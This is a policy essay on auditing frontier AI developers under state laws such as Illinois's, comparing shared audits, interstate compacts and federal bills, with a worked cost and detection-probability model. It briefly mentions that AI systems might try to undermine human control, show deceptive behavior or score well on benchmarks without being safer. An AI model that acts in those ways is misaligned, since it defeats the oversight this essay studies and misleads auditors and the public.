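Few people are qualified to audit frontier AI developers. Suppose six developers each needed a team the size of the one Apollo is sending to OpenAI, which is six people for four months. One round of audits would take 144 months of work, or 12 people working full time for a year. If three states each insisted on a separate audit, they would need 36. There may not be 36 qualified people who are willing to audit and free of conflicts, because developers compete for the same staff. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that California needs to strengthen its ecosystem for evaluating and assessing AI. The shortage is a strong argument for sharing audits, since one good team could do a careful audit in place of three hurried ones.

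It also makes a shared blind spot more likely. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which it received access to several developers' most capable internal models and wrote a private report for each company. It then published a joint report after the companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose. Working across companies helps an evaluator notice when one of them does something unusual. But if METR misjudged a kind of risk, it could do so at every company, and every state that accepted its audits would make the same mistake.

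This danger is greater because the science is immature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing and verifying has run ahead of the methods. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and developers may have trained their models to do well on the available benchmarks without making them safer. Two auditing firms that used the same benchmark would then reach the same wrong answer, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Cotra's objection applies less to the Illinois audit as written, because checking whether a developer kept its promises does not require a settled science of risk, but it would apply much more to any state that treated a clean audit as evidence that a model was safe.

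The developer controls what every auditor sees, so hiring more firms would not ensure that auditors see everything. OpenAI, for example, decides whether Transluce gets any access beyond the agreed terms. If a company kept the same team or archive out of every auditor's reach, ten independent firms would all miss it. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. States should require every auditor to publish the same information, and should compare it across developers.

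An auditor with many clients is also a tempting target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A successful attack on an auditor that held notes on every large developer would do far more damage. That is the best reason to let developers restrict copying, even though the restriction makes audits harder to check.

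Auditors can also depend on developers for money. A firm whose only audit clients are six developers loses a sixth of its audit income if one leaves, and a firm with two clients loses half. METR raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably withstand losing a developer's goodwill. Transluce accepts no payment for its six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers the pilot's computing costs. Few firms could audit every developer yearly on those terms.

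States could reduce these risks by requiring each developer to change auditors every few years, though with so few firms, the same two or three might just swap clients. States might do better to start with the overlap that OpenAI has already accepted, in which Apollo, METR and Transluce will each look for deceptive or uncontrolled behavior from a different angle. One team's result can then expose a weakness in another's. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. If an auditor recorded its tests well enough for a rival to repeat them, a state accepting the audit would not have to rely on either firm's word.

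### Checking the state that others rely on

The state office that receives an audit also needs checking. If Illinois officials filed the reports without reading them, nobody with legal power would question a weak one, and the states that had accepted it might assume that Illinois had reviewed it. State financial agencies handle a similar problem through accreditation. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors accredits banking, mortgage and money transmitter supervisors through reviews every five years, and insurance departments have a similar program. Accreditation gives other states some reason to trust an agency's examinations.

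The evidence that this works is indirect. Better-trained state bank examiners came closer to the federal standard, so a review that pushed agencies to train their staff might well improve their work. Maryland gives a clearer example of what outside reviewers can do. Its nursing board found most of its missing records on the false diplomas after state auditors exposed the gap. It may have helped that the auditors were not the board's peers. Regulators who review one another have some reason to go easy on each other, and CSBS's lenient scoring for sharing and accepting reports suggests that they sometimes do.

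An accreditation review of a state AI office would need to examine its files as well as its policies. Reviewers from another state could pick several audit reports and ask who read each one, what that person asked the developer, whether the office challenged any redactions, and what happened after the auditor found a material deviation. They could also check whether the office has anyone who can understand a model evaluation and whether it protects what developers send it. The Illinois agency is an emergency management office, so it would make sense to check its technical staff first.

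A five-year review cycle would be too slow. The first Illinois audits begin in 2028, so other states would have relied on five years of reports before a review in 2033. A small group of states could review one another's offices after the first round of audits and then every two years. With so few offices, the reviewers would soon know each other well, so the group should include an outsider, such as a state auditor or bank examiner who has done this kind of review.

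## Federal standards in place of state audits

Peer reviews, shared databases and acceptance clauses would help states manage without a federal audit. Congress could make most of these measures unnecessary by requiring one. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois each have a clause on what happens when a federal rule covers the same subject.

### How following a federal rule can satisfy a state

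According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, all three clauses work in the same way:

1. The responsible state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter.
2. A developer that prefers the federal rule files a declaration that it will follow it.
3. While the developer complies with the federal rule, it counts as complying with the matching state requirements. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks state law.

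The last step can leave a developer under stricter requirements than before. Suppose Illinois designated a federal rule that required incident reports within 48 hours, and a developer that had chosen the rule reported an incident after 60 hours. The developer would have violated the Illinois act even though it met the state's own 72-hour deadline. It is less clear whether the state could fine the developer, because the act's penalty section lists particular failures, such as not reporting an incident as the act itself requires, and does not include breaking a designated federal rule. A developer could withdraw its declaration and return to the state's rules.

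In California and New York, the clause covers only incident reports. If either state later required audits, a federal audit would not count toward the new duty unless legislators also widened the clause.

In Illinois, the clause also covers the framework and the audit, but the General Assembly made it hard to use. To qualify, a federal rule must require incident reporting at least as strict as the state's, though the reports need not go to Illinois. It must also aim to reduce catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways and require independent third-party audits, on equivalent or stricter terms, of both the developer's risk assessments and its incident reporting.

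A federal rule has to meet all of these conditions, so failing one is enough to disqualify it. A federal law with excellent audits but California's 15-day deadline for incident reports would probably not qualify in Illinois. The audit condition also covers incident reporting, which the audit that Illinois itself requires does not, so Illinois might not accept a federal audit even if Congress copied the state's audit clause word for word. The phrase "substantially equivalent" gives the state's emergency management agency some room to interpret the conditions generously.

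No state appears to have designated a federal rule yet, and Morrison Foerster describes designation as a future possibility. In Illinois, nothing could qualify because no federal rule requires AI developers to undergo audits, yet the Illinois act directs the agency to designate "one or more" such rules.

The closest thing to a federal audit requirement is a voluntary pledge. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also promised to have internal safety teams by the same date and minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The pledge sets no deadline for finishing the audits. Illinois could not designate it in place of state audits because it doesn't require anyone to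 be audited, but audit firms hired under it will have a head start when compulsory audits begin in 2028.

The clauses also give the state laws some legal protection. Federal law can override, or *preempt*, state law expressly or by implication, for instance when a company cannot follow both. Morrison Foerster argues that the clauses reduce the risk of implied preemption, because a developer that can comply with Illinois law by following the federal rule will find it harder to claim a conflict. The clauses would not protect state laws if Congress expressly barred states from regulating.

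### A federal floor for mortgage licensing

Congress can also set a minimum standard and leave states to run it. It did this for mortgage loan originators in the SAFE Act, passed in July 2008 during the housing collapse. The act required courses and a written test, and it barred applicants convicted of any felony in the previous seven years. It permanently barred anyone who had been convicted of a felony involving fraud, dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering, or who had had an originator license revoked in any state. States could set stricter requirements.

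The act gave legislatures one year to pass a law that met the standard, or two if they held sessions only every other year. If a state missed the deadline, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) would license originators there directly, although it could give more time to a state that was trying in good faith. CSBS and an association of mortgage regulators drafted a model law that HUD accepted as sufficient, so a legislature could comply by passing it.

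All 50 states had done so within about two years, and HUD never had to take over. The model law for money transmitters carried no such threat, and in five years 31 states have adopted it, some only in part.

Despite the common minimum standards, originators still need a license from every state where they do business, and those who changed states could lose months of work waiting for a new one. Congress addressed this delay only in 2018, when it let experienced originators work for up to 120 days while their applications were pending. Bank employees have to register but can skip the test and the required courses. The act also deals mainly with individual originators, so it could do little about a company with unreliable records, such as Ocwen. It made cooperation among regulators easier, though, by protecting the confidentiality of records they share through the licensing system.

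An AI version would set minimum contents for an audit, let states require and enforce it, and have a federal agency step in where they did not. The threat of federal intervention would probably be weaker than in 2008, when many states already supervised the mortgage business and wanted to keep control of it. Only Illinois has an AI audit to protect, and legislators elsewhere might be happy to let the federal government do the work. Their inaction would matter less than with mortgages, since one federal audit of each developer could cover every state that had not acted.

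The states that did act would still need to accept one another's audits. Otherwise a developer would go through several audits to the same minimum standard.

### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have made most of the state laws' content federal law. Large frontier developers would have had to publish and follow a framework, report incidents, and hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

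Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws. The first audit would be due within a year of enactment, with later audits every six months. The IVO would check compliance, as the Illinois auditor will, and also judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, which Illinois does not require. CAISI's director could order extra audits, for example after a critical safety incident. But developers would have 15 days to report an incident, compared with three in New York and Illinois.

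State attorneys general could opt in to receive all the non-public information from the audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Under Illinois law, the state's Attorney General is entitled only to a redacted report. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal rules.

In exchange, states could not enforce any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model for three years. Trahan's office distinguishes between laws that the draft would "federalize", including all three frontier laws, and laws that it would "preempt", such as a California law on summaries of training data. The effect on states would be mostly the same. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the ban to affect the three frontier laws most, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concludes that it could preempt them. The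 Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override those laws, which is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' own description.

If Congress had enacted the draft on January 1, 2027, the ban would have lasted until January 1, 2030. Illinois would have lost its audits for 2028 and 2029, and each developer would have undergone about five federal audits. The draft would therefore have prevented duplicate audits by different states while still requiring at least as many audits as Illinois alone does.

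### The FRONTIER Act, before and after revision

Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require a yearly compliance audit for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed IVO to continuously assess whether their safeguards were good enough.

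The yearly audit in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes almost directly from Illinois. The act has the same test of an auditor's competence, with the same loophole for a consultant who once hired a safety researcher.

The rules for IVOs are much tougher than those for auditors in Illinois, which has no penalty for careless auditing. An IVO would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to carry unacceptable risk, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice.

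Under the July bill, states could not impose new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the ban was aimed at, which suggests that the word "new" would not spare laws already on the books. The summary mentions no expiry date for the ban.

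The ban could also have left some developers with no audit requirement. Illinois law would require an audit of a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $900 million on AI over three years. Under the ban, Illinois could not have enforced that requirement, and the developer's spending would have been below the federal threshold.

According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the July version would let states keep their powers over child safety, privacy and consumer protection, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge backed the bill because of that change. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another advocacy group, objected that the bill would still preempt state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* treats it as an advance on the June draft.

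Trahan has since revised the bill again, and the new version would leave stronger state laws in force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the least prescriptive of the three serious proposals now before Congress, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft

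The other two proposals are more demanding, and neither would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a developer could release an advanced model. IVOs would assess the models, as under the FRONTIER Act.

The SAFE AI Act, unrelated to the 2008 mortgage law, is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. In the terms used for money transmitters, this would be called an examination, not an audit. The government could block models that failed its safety standards and require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

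Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but criticize its timing, since most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, these measures would start around July 2028, when the first Illinois audits should already be under way.

A federal examination might be more rigorous than anything Illinois requires and still not meet the state's equivalence clause. The clause requires independent third-party audits, and government evaluators are arguably not a third party in that sense. Unless the final bill also required a private audit, a developer could have federal staff testing its models and still need a yearly audit of its paperwork to comply with Illinois law.

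| | Who would check developers | Effect on state audits | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Licensed IVOs, every six months | Displaces them for three years and absorbs much of their content | Discussion draft from June |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | A yearly auditor, plus licensed IVOs for the largest developers | Displaces them | Introduced; Trahan has since revised it |
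| FRONTIER Act, revised | IVOs | Adds to them | Pending, without Obernolte |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs, with federal approval before release | Adds to them | Pending |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Adds to them | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

None of these bills is law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor as of mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, lapses and must be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues note that Democrats take control of Congress in January, and the direction of the recent bills suggests that a new version would leave more room for states than the June draft did.

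### The case for one federal regime

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, credit the states with serious work, but their main argument is that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, adds the industry's usual concern about a "patchwork of state regulations".

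The first argument is stronger. A state that finds a model dangerous can seek a penalty, but it cannot protect its residents from the same model running elsewhere. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days based on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for a renewable 90 days based on a final finding. A federal agency would also be less exposed to the local pressures that seem to have made state bank examiners lenient, though federal officials may want to protect an industry they consider strategically important.

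The patchwork argument is weaker for now. There is only one state audit mandate, and the three frontier laws are very similar.

Most published replies on the states' behalf come from advocacy groups. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". In the same article, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attempt at a bipartisan bill but thought "the states should continue to lead on AI protections". In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signatories want federal rules, including compulsory independent audits, as a minimum that states can exceed.

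The disagreement is therefore mostly about who may raise the standard later. Trahan's office described the June draft as "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers", so that developers would still be supervised if one federal office failed. This addresses the concern about weak enforcement, because a state attorney general could sue if the federal government did nothing, but it does not help if the standard itself is poor. If auditors found in 2028 that they could not do their job without private interviews with staff, a state could add that right if the federal standard were a minimum that states could exceed, but would have to wait for Congress or the Commerce Department if it were a ceiling.

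Congress has shown little support for a broad ceiling. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and the bans proposed since then have been narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group criticized even the June draft for doing too little about advanced AI.

A federal floor would not solve the states' coordination problem unless they also agreed to accept the federal audit as meeting their own requirements. Illinois already has an equivalence clause for this, and a state that copies its audit requirement should copy the clause too, but drop the condition that the federal audit cover incident reporting. If the state used California's narrower clause instead, a developer could pass a thorough federal audit every year and still have to hire a second auditor for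 that state.

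## One audit for five states: a worked comparison

Until Congress acts, the states would have to organize any shared audit themselves. To see what sharing would change, imagine a developer called Alder, based in California, that sells its models nationwide. Suppose that by 2030 five states require it to have a yearly audit: California, Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan and New York. The group is plausible because *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists frontier AI laws or bills in these five states as sharing the same priorities. But only Illinois has an audit mandate today. A Michigan bill would have added one, and New York legislators proposed one in October 2026, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The audit duties in California and Massachusetts are invented for illustration, as are the hours and probabilities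 in this comparison.

Alder promises in its framework that two senior safety staff will approve any in-house model before it gets internet access. In March 2030 one team skipped the approval, and Alder has not noticed.

### Alder's year under three arrangements

With five separate audits, Alder hires an auditor for each state. Each legislature has set its own scope, so the five teams send separate document requests that mostly overlap. Alder's safety staff explain the internet rule five times, which takes them away from safety work. In June the Illinois auditor checks a sample of approvals that happens not to include the one from March. In August the New York auditor picks that approval and reports a material deviation. In October the Michigan auditor finds it too, accepts Alder's explanation, and reports substantial compliance. Each state gets a report on its own law and can question it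 without asking anyone else. Alder could save some money by hiring one firm for all five audits, but that firm would still have to meet five deadlines and use five report formats.

If Illinois is the lead state, it collects questions from the other four in January and agrees on a scope with them. Alder hires one auditor, who must meet the strictest of the five states' rules on competence and independence. The auditor examines the files once, writes a common report, and adds a short supplement for each state. A state can refuse the report if its law has an acceptance clause that allows this, and any state can still penalize Alder. Because all five states rely on the same examination, they all miss the skipped approval if the auditor does.

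Under a compact, a commission with one vote per state sets the scope by rule. The drafters could let Alder choose its auditor, or they could have the commission hire the auditor and charge Alder a fee, which would stop Alder from shopping for a lenient firm. Every member receives the full report and must accept it. A member that wants to reopen the audit needs a majority of the commission, though it can still sue Alder under its own law. If the compact moved on the revised nursing compact's schedule, the states would need to agree on a text by about May 2027 to have it in place by January 2030.

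| | Five separate audits | Lead state with supplements | Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor | Alder, five times | Alder, once, under the strictest state's rules | The commission, with Alder's money |
| Who sets the scope | Each legislature | The lead state, after consulting the others | The commission, by majority vote |
| What each state receives | A report on its own law | The common report and its own supplement | The full common report |
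| Who can reopen the matter | Each state, for its own audit | Any state, by refusing the report or asking the lead state to question it | A majority of the commission |

### What each arrangement costs

Suppose that the work common to all five states takes 1,000 hours and that each state needs another 100 hours for its own requirements. Five separate audits take 5 × 1,100 = 5,500 hours. A shared audit takes 1,000 + 5 × 100 = 1,500 hours, or 73% less.

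The saving of 4,000 hours comes entirely from doing the common work once instead of five times. If New York's own part took six times as long, both totals would rise by 500 hours and the saving would stay the same. The saving would shrink only if there were less common work. With 600 hours of common work and 500 hours specific to each state, separate audits would still take 5,500 hours, but a shared one would take 3,100, a saving of 44%. For now the first split looks more realistic, given the "overwhelming convergence" that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees between the California and New York laws.

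A real audit could easily take more than 1,000 hours. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, which is about 3,800 hours at 160 hours per person per month. If the work common to all five states took that long, five separate audits would take 19,500 hours and a shared audit would take 4,300.

Coordination also takes time, because states have to agree on a scope, answer each other's questions and settle disputes. The money transmitters' licensing agreement saved only 9% of licensing time in 2023. If coordination added 300 hours, a shared audit for five states would take 1,800. Even two states would save time, spending 1,500 hours instead of 2,200. That matters because the first sharing arrangement will probably have two members, Illinois and whichever state copies it next.

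A compact could save a little more by replacing the states' different requirements with one set, which would remove at most the 500 hours of supplements per developer. For six developers that is 3,000 hours a year, less than two people's full-time work, and a commission with its own staff would probably cost more. Because a compact would be hard to defend on cost, the case for it is that developers and states could rely on it.

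### What each arrangement would catch

Let *p* be the chance that an audit team finds and reports a given defect, provided that its method could reveal the defect at all. Let *c* be the chance that the defect lies in a shared blind spot, where no team would find it. A skipped approval is in the blind spot if, for example, Alder's log omits it and every auditor relies on the log. If the teams are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one of *n* teams finds the defect is

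(1 − *c*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*).

One team misses a visible defect with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* teams miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The first factor excludes defects that nobody can see.

If *p* = 0.7, *c* = 0.1 and there are 100 defects, ten are in the blind spot, so no number of audits can find more than 90. One team finds 70% of those 90, which is 63. A second team finds 70% of the remaining 27, which brings the total to about 82. Five teams find about 90. The second audit adds 19 defects for its 1,000 hours of common work, while the last three together add only eight for 3,000 hours.

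One deeper audit does nearly as well as two ordinary ones. A team that worked long enough to reach *p* = 0.9 would find 81 of the 100. How long that takes depends on how auditors' returns diminish. If extra hours work like extra independent attempts, it takes about 1,900 hours of common work instead of 1,000.

Only a team with a different method or different sources of evidence can change *c*; more or longer audits do not. Suppose two teams use different methods and each is unable to detect ten defects, five of which are the same for both. Together they find 91% of the 85 defects that both can detect and seven of the ten that only one can detect. The total is 84, only slightly more than two teams with the same method would find.

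The advantage grows with the size of the blind spot, which may well be larger for AI if a few firms audit every developer. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with *c* = 0.3, again assuming that half of each method's blind spot is shared.

| | Hours, including state supplements | Chance of finding a defect, *c* = 0.1 | Chance of finding a defect, *c* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared audit | 1,500 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
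| One deeper shared audit | About 2,400 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Two shared audits, same method | 2,500 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Two shared audits, different methods | 2,500 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Five separate audits, same method | 5,500 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

With the larger blind spot, two teams with different methods do about as well as five with the same method and take less than half the hours.

New York may supply a second method. *New York Will Independently Test AI Models* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the state's research center will check AI companies' work itself. Unlike an auditor who checks only compliance, a laboratory that runs its own tests could find that a model is dangerous even though the developer followed every procedure. New York's tests would add much less if they repeated the developer's.

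The formula also shows a weakness in separate audits. The figure of 0.90 is the chance that at least one auditor finds the defect. New York learns of it from its own auditor with probability 0.63, the same as from a shared audit. In Alder's case, Illinois would have learned about the skipped approval only if it had received New York's report with the relevant lines intact. If five states pay for five audits and do not exchange complete reports, each is no better informed than if they had shared one, at almost four times the cost.

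But a shared audit makes the choice of auditor matter much more. If Alder picks a lenient firm with *p* = 0.5, the chance of finding a defect falls from 0.63 to 0.45. Five such firms working separately would still find 87 of the 100 defects between them. The evidence on state bank examiners makes lenient auditors a realistic worry, and this risk is the best argument for having a state or a commission hire the auditor.

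Access and time also affect *p*. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that outside researchers who reviewed the July attack on Hugging Face had limited access to company information and only a few days. Five audits with those limits would probably achieve less than one with proper access.

The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* repeats the objection that audits without a trusted evaluation framework would be inconsistent. This is a reasonable worry about *p*, since an auditor with no standard may not recognize a defect. But some inconsistency is useful, because auditors who work differently are less likely to miss the same things. States should want auditors to agree on what counts as a material deviation while leaving them free to look for it in different ways.

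### Spending part of the savings on safeguards

A shared audit saves enough hours for the states to add several safeguards. The five below address different weaknesses, and some suit one arrangement better than another.

| Safeguard | Weakness it addresses | Extra hours | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second team repeats a sample of the work | A careless or lenient first team; also the blind spot, if the method differs | 200 | Lead state or compact |
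| Rotating the lead state | Officials who go easy on a developer | Few | Lead state |
| A right to add questions | A scope that ignores one state's concerns | 100 (20 per state) | Lead state or compact |
| A written reason for refusing acceptance | Unexplained refusals and doubts that other states never hear about | Few | Lead state, or as a formal objection under a compact |
| An early re-audit after a major model change | Defects that appear after the auditor has left | 400 | All three |

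The *second team* would find few defects directly. If it repeats a fifth of the work, it covers about five of the 27 visible defects that the first team missed and finds four of them. Its main use is to measure the first team. Suppose the second team finds ten defects in its sample without knowing what the first team reported. If the first team had reported seven of them, the first team's *p* is probably around 0.7. If it had reported only three, the states should redo the audit. One company may not have ten defects in a year, so states would have to pool results across developers and years before drawing firm conclusions. The comparison also cannot reveal defects that neither team can see, so the second team should use a different method where possible.

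*Rotation* changes which officials read and question the report but not who the auditor is, so it affects *p* or *c* only if a new firm comes in too. With five states and several developers, each state could lead for a different developer in the same year, which would let the states compare how hard each office presses. The offices would need comparable staff for this, and New York's got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). But New York's office sits within a financial regulator with a record of tough cybersecurity enforcement, and National Law Review tells developers to expect similarly intensive examinations from it, so New York could become a strong lead state once the office is staffed.

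The *right to add questions* costs little and could make the audit more thorough. If Michigan asks in January how Alder controls its in-house models' internet access, the auditor will probably check every approval instead of a sample. States with different concerns will direct the auditor to different areas, which may shrink the blind spot a little. A compact would need a rule that prevents a majority from removing one member's question.

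*Written reasons* work differently under a compact, because its members have given up the power to refuse. A member could instead file a formal objection that the commission must answer within a fixed time. Every state should see the reason for any refusal or objection.

An *early re-audit* makes up for the frequent checks that separate audits happen to provide. Five audits spread evenly over the year put an auditor in Alder's offices every 2.4 months, so on average the next audit begins a little over a month after a new lapse. With one audit a year, the average gap is six months. If Alder releases a much more capable model in September, just after its shared audit ends, nobody outside the company may check how it handled the release until the following year.

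*AI Audits* proposes triggers that would suit the re-audit. Under its proposal, regulators could order an independent evaluation after a major capability upgrade, a material change in a model's architecture or in how widely the developer deploys it, a safety incident, or evidence that nobody can reproduce the developer's test logs. The memo proposed these triggers as a replacement for a yearly audit, but they would work equally well between audits. Limiting the re-audit to the new model and the procedures it affects would avoid repeating the full audit.

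With all five safeguards, Alder's shared audit would take about 2,200 hours, 40% of the total for separate audits. Replacing the sample with a complete second audit by a different method would raise that to about 3,000 hours, or 55%. The second audit seems the best use of the money if the states can find another qualified team. If they cannot, the sample is a sensible fallback.

### Existing forums and proposals

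No published proposal appears to call for an interstate compact on AI or for a single audit that several states would accept. *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) uses "compact" to mean a bargain between Washington and the states, with strong federal standards that preserve state authority. State officials could, however, discuss a shared audit in several existing groups.

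The largest is the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a bipartisan group of more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states. Its main aim is a shared understanding of new technologies and the policy questions they raise, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*. The Forum, a nonprofit, convened and administered the group until February 2025. The group continued without it, and that May its members were preparing an open letter against a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). *FPF no longer coordinates the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* (Polonetsky, 2025) lists a New York senator and a California privacy official among the steering committee members, but nobody from Illinois.

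Princeton University opened a second venue, the State AI Policy Forum, in September 2025. In *The State AI Policy Forum*, Kshirsagar (2025) describes it as a neutral place for legislators to get evidence about what AI systems do, away from lobbyists and advocates.

Legislators have cooperated most readily to defend their own powers. In June 2026, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year ban on state laws in the draft Great American AI Act, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Senator Michael Moore's office. A Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led the effort. Signing a letter is much easier than agreeing on an auditor, but the letter shows that legislators have contacts across party lines.

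Enforcement officials have their own groups, which are closer to what a shared audit would need. State privacy enforcers formed the bipartisan Consortium of Privacy Regulators in 2025, and Perkins Coie reports that enforcers from California, Connecticut, Delaware and Indiana described their joint work at a 2026 conference. The Attorney General Alliance launched an AI task force for state attorneys general in November 2025. Orrick (2026) notes that the task force partners with OpenAI and Microsoft and focuses particularly on protecting children. It would be awkward to plan audits of developers in a group that has them as partners, so the privacy consortium is the better model.

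In October 2026, Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a bipartisan governors' group on AI, saying that governors could not "just sit on our hands" while Washington failed to act. In the month before, governors in California, Illinois, Maryland, Oregon and Virginia had issued executive orders or taken other steps on AI standards (Sloan (2026), *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*). On November 22 the group published principles to promote consistency between state frameworks and inform the new Congress (National Governors Association (2026), *Governors Call for AI Action*). But the governors want a federal framework for national risks, with states protecting consumers, workers and children (Stanciuc (2026), *‘Humans must stay in control’*). The catastrophic risks that Illinois audits will cover are national risks, which this division would leave to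 the federal government. Governors might therefore back a shared state audit as a stopgap, but they seem unlikely to build a permanent commission.

Some sponsors of the frontier laws agree. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois act in the state House, told NBC News, "The states shouldn't be doing this," and said a federal approach would be best. The Center for American Entrepreneurship quotes the interview.

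Didech and four other sponsors from California, Illinois and New York also acted together on September 3, 2026, when they asked AI companies to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework," under which the companies would slow the race until progress on safety had overtaken it. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes, et al., 2026) calls for a framework that the companies negotiate jointly and third parties can verify, and says it would not replace government action. The statement asks nothing of the sponsors' own states and contains no plan for a shared audit. Still, third parties who checked the pace of development at every company would see evidence that a compliance auditor might not, such as how much computing power each company was using. States could treat them as a second audit team with a different method.

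New York's RAISE Act 2.0 could create a second audit mandate sooner than any other proposal. Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the five sponsors, introduced it with Assemblymember Jordan Wright. According to StateScoop, state-licensed independent examiners would evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments, which goes well beyond the Illinois audit's check of compliance. Developers would report quarterly to the state on how much of their AI research is automated, and would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk. Those reports could trigger an early re-audit in every state that shared the audit.

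The bill would also make sharing harder in one respect, because it covers developers by spending (more than $1 billion on frontier models in three years), whereas Illinois covers them by revenue. A well-funded company with nothing on sale would need an audit in New York but not in Illinois. For a company like Alder, which meets both tests, a New York examiner could do the deeper evaluation and the compliance check together, as long as both states recognized that examiner. Illinois has no licensing system that would prevent this.

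*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, September 2026) is the closest thing to a plan for joint supervision. Narayan proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for sharing confidential frontier AI reports with other states. The article stresses that some of the most serious risks may arise from models that companies run only in-house. The plan would not oblige any state to accept another's audit or save auditors any time. But separate audits reach the 0.90 in the calculation only if the states see one another's findings, and a channel that needs no new law could be running before the first Illinois report arrives.
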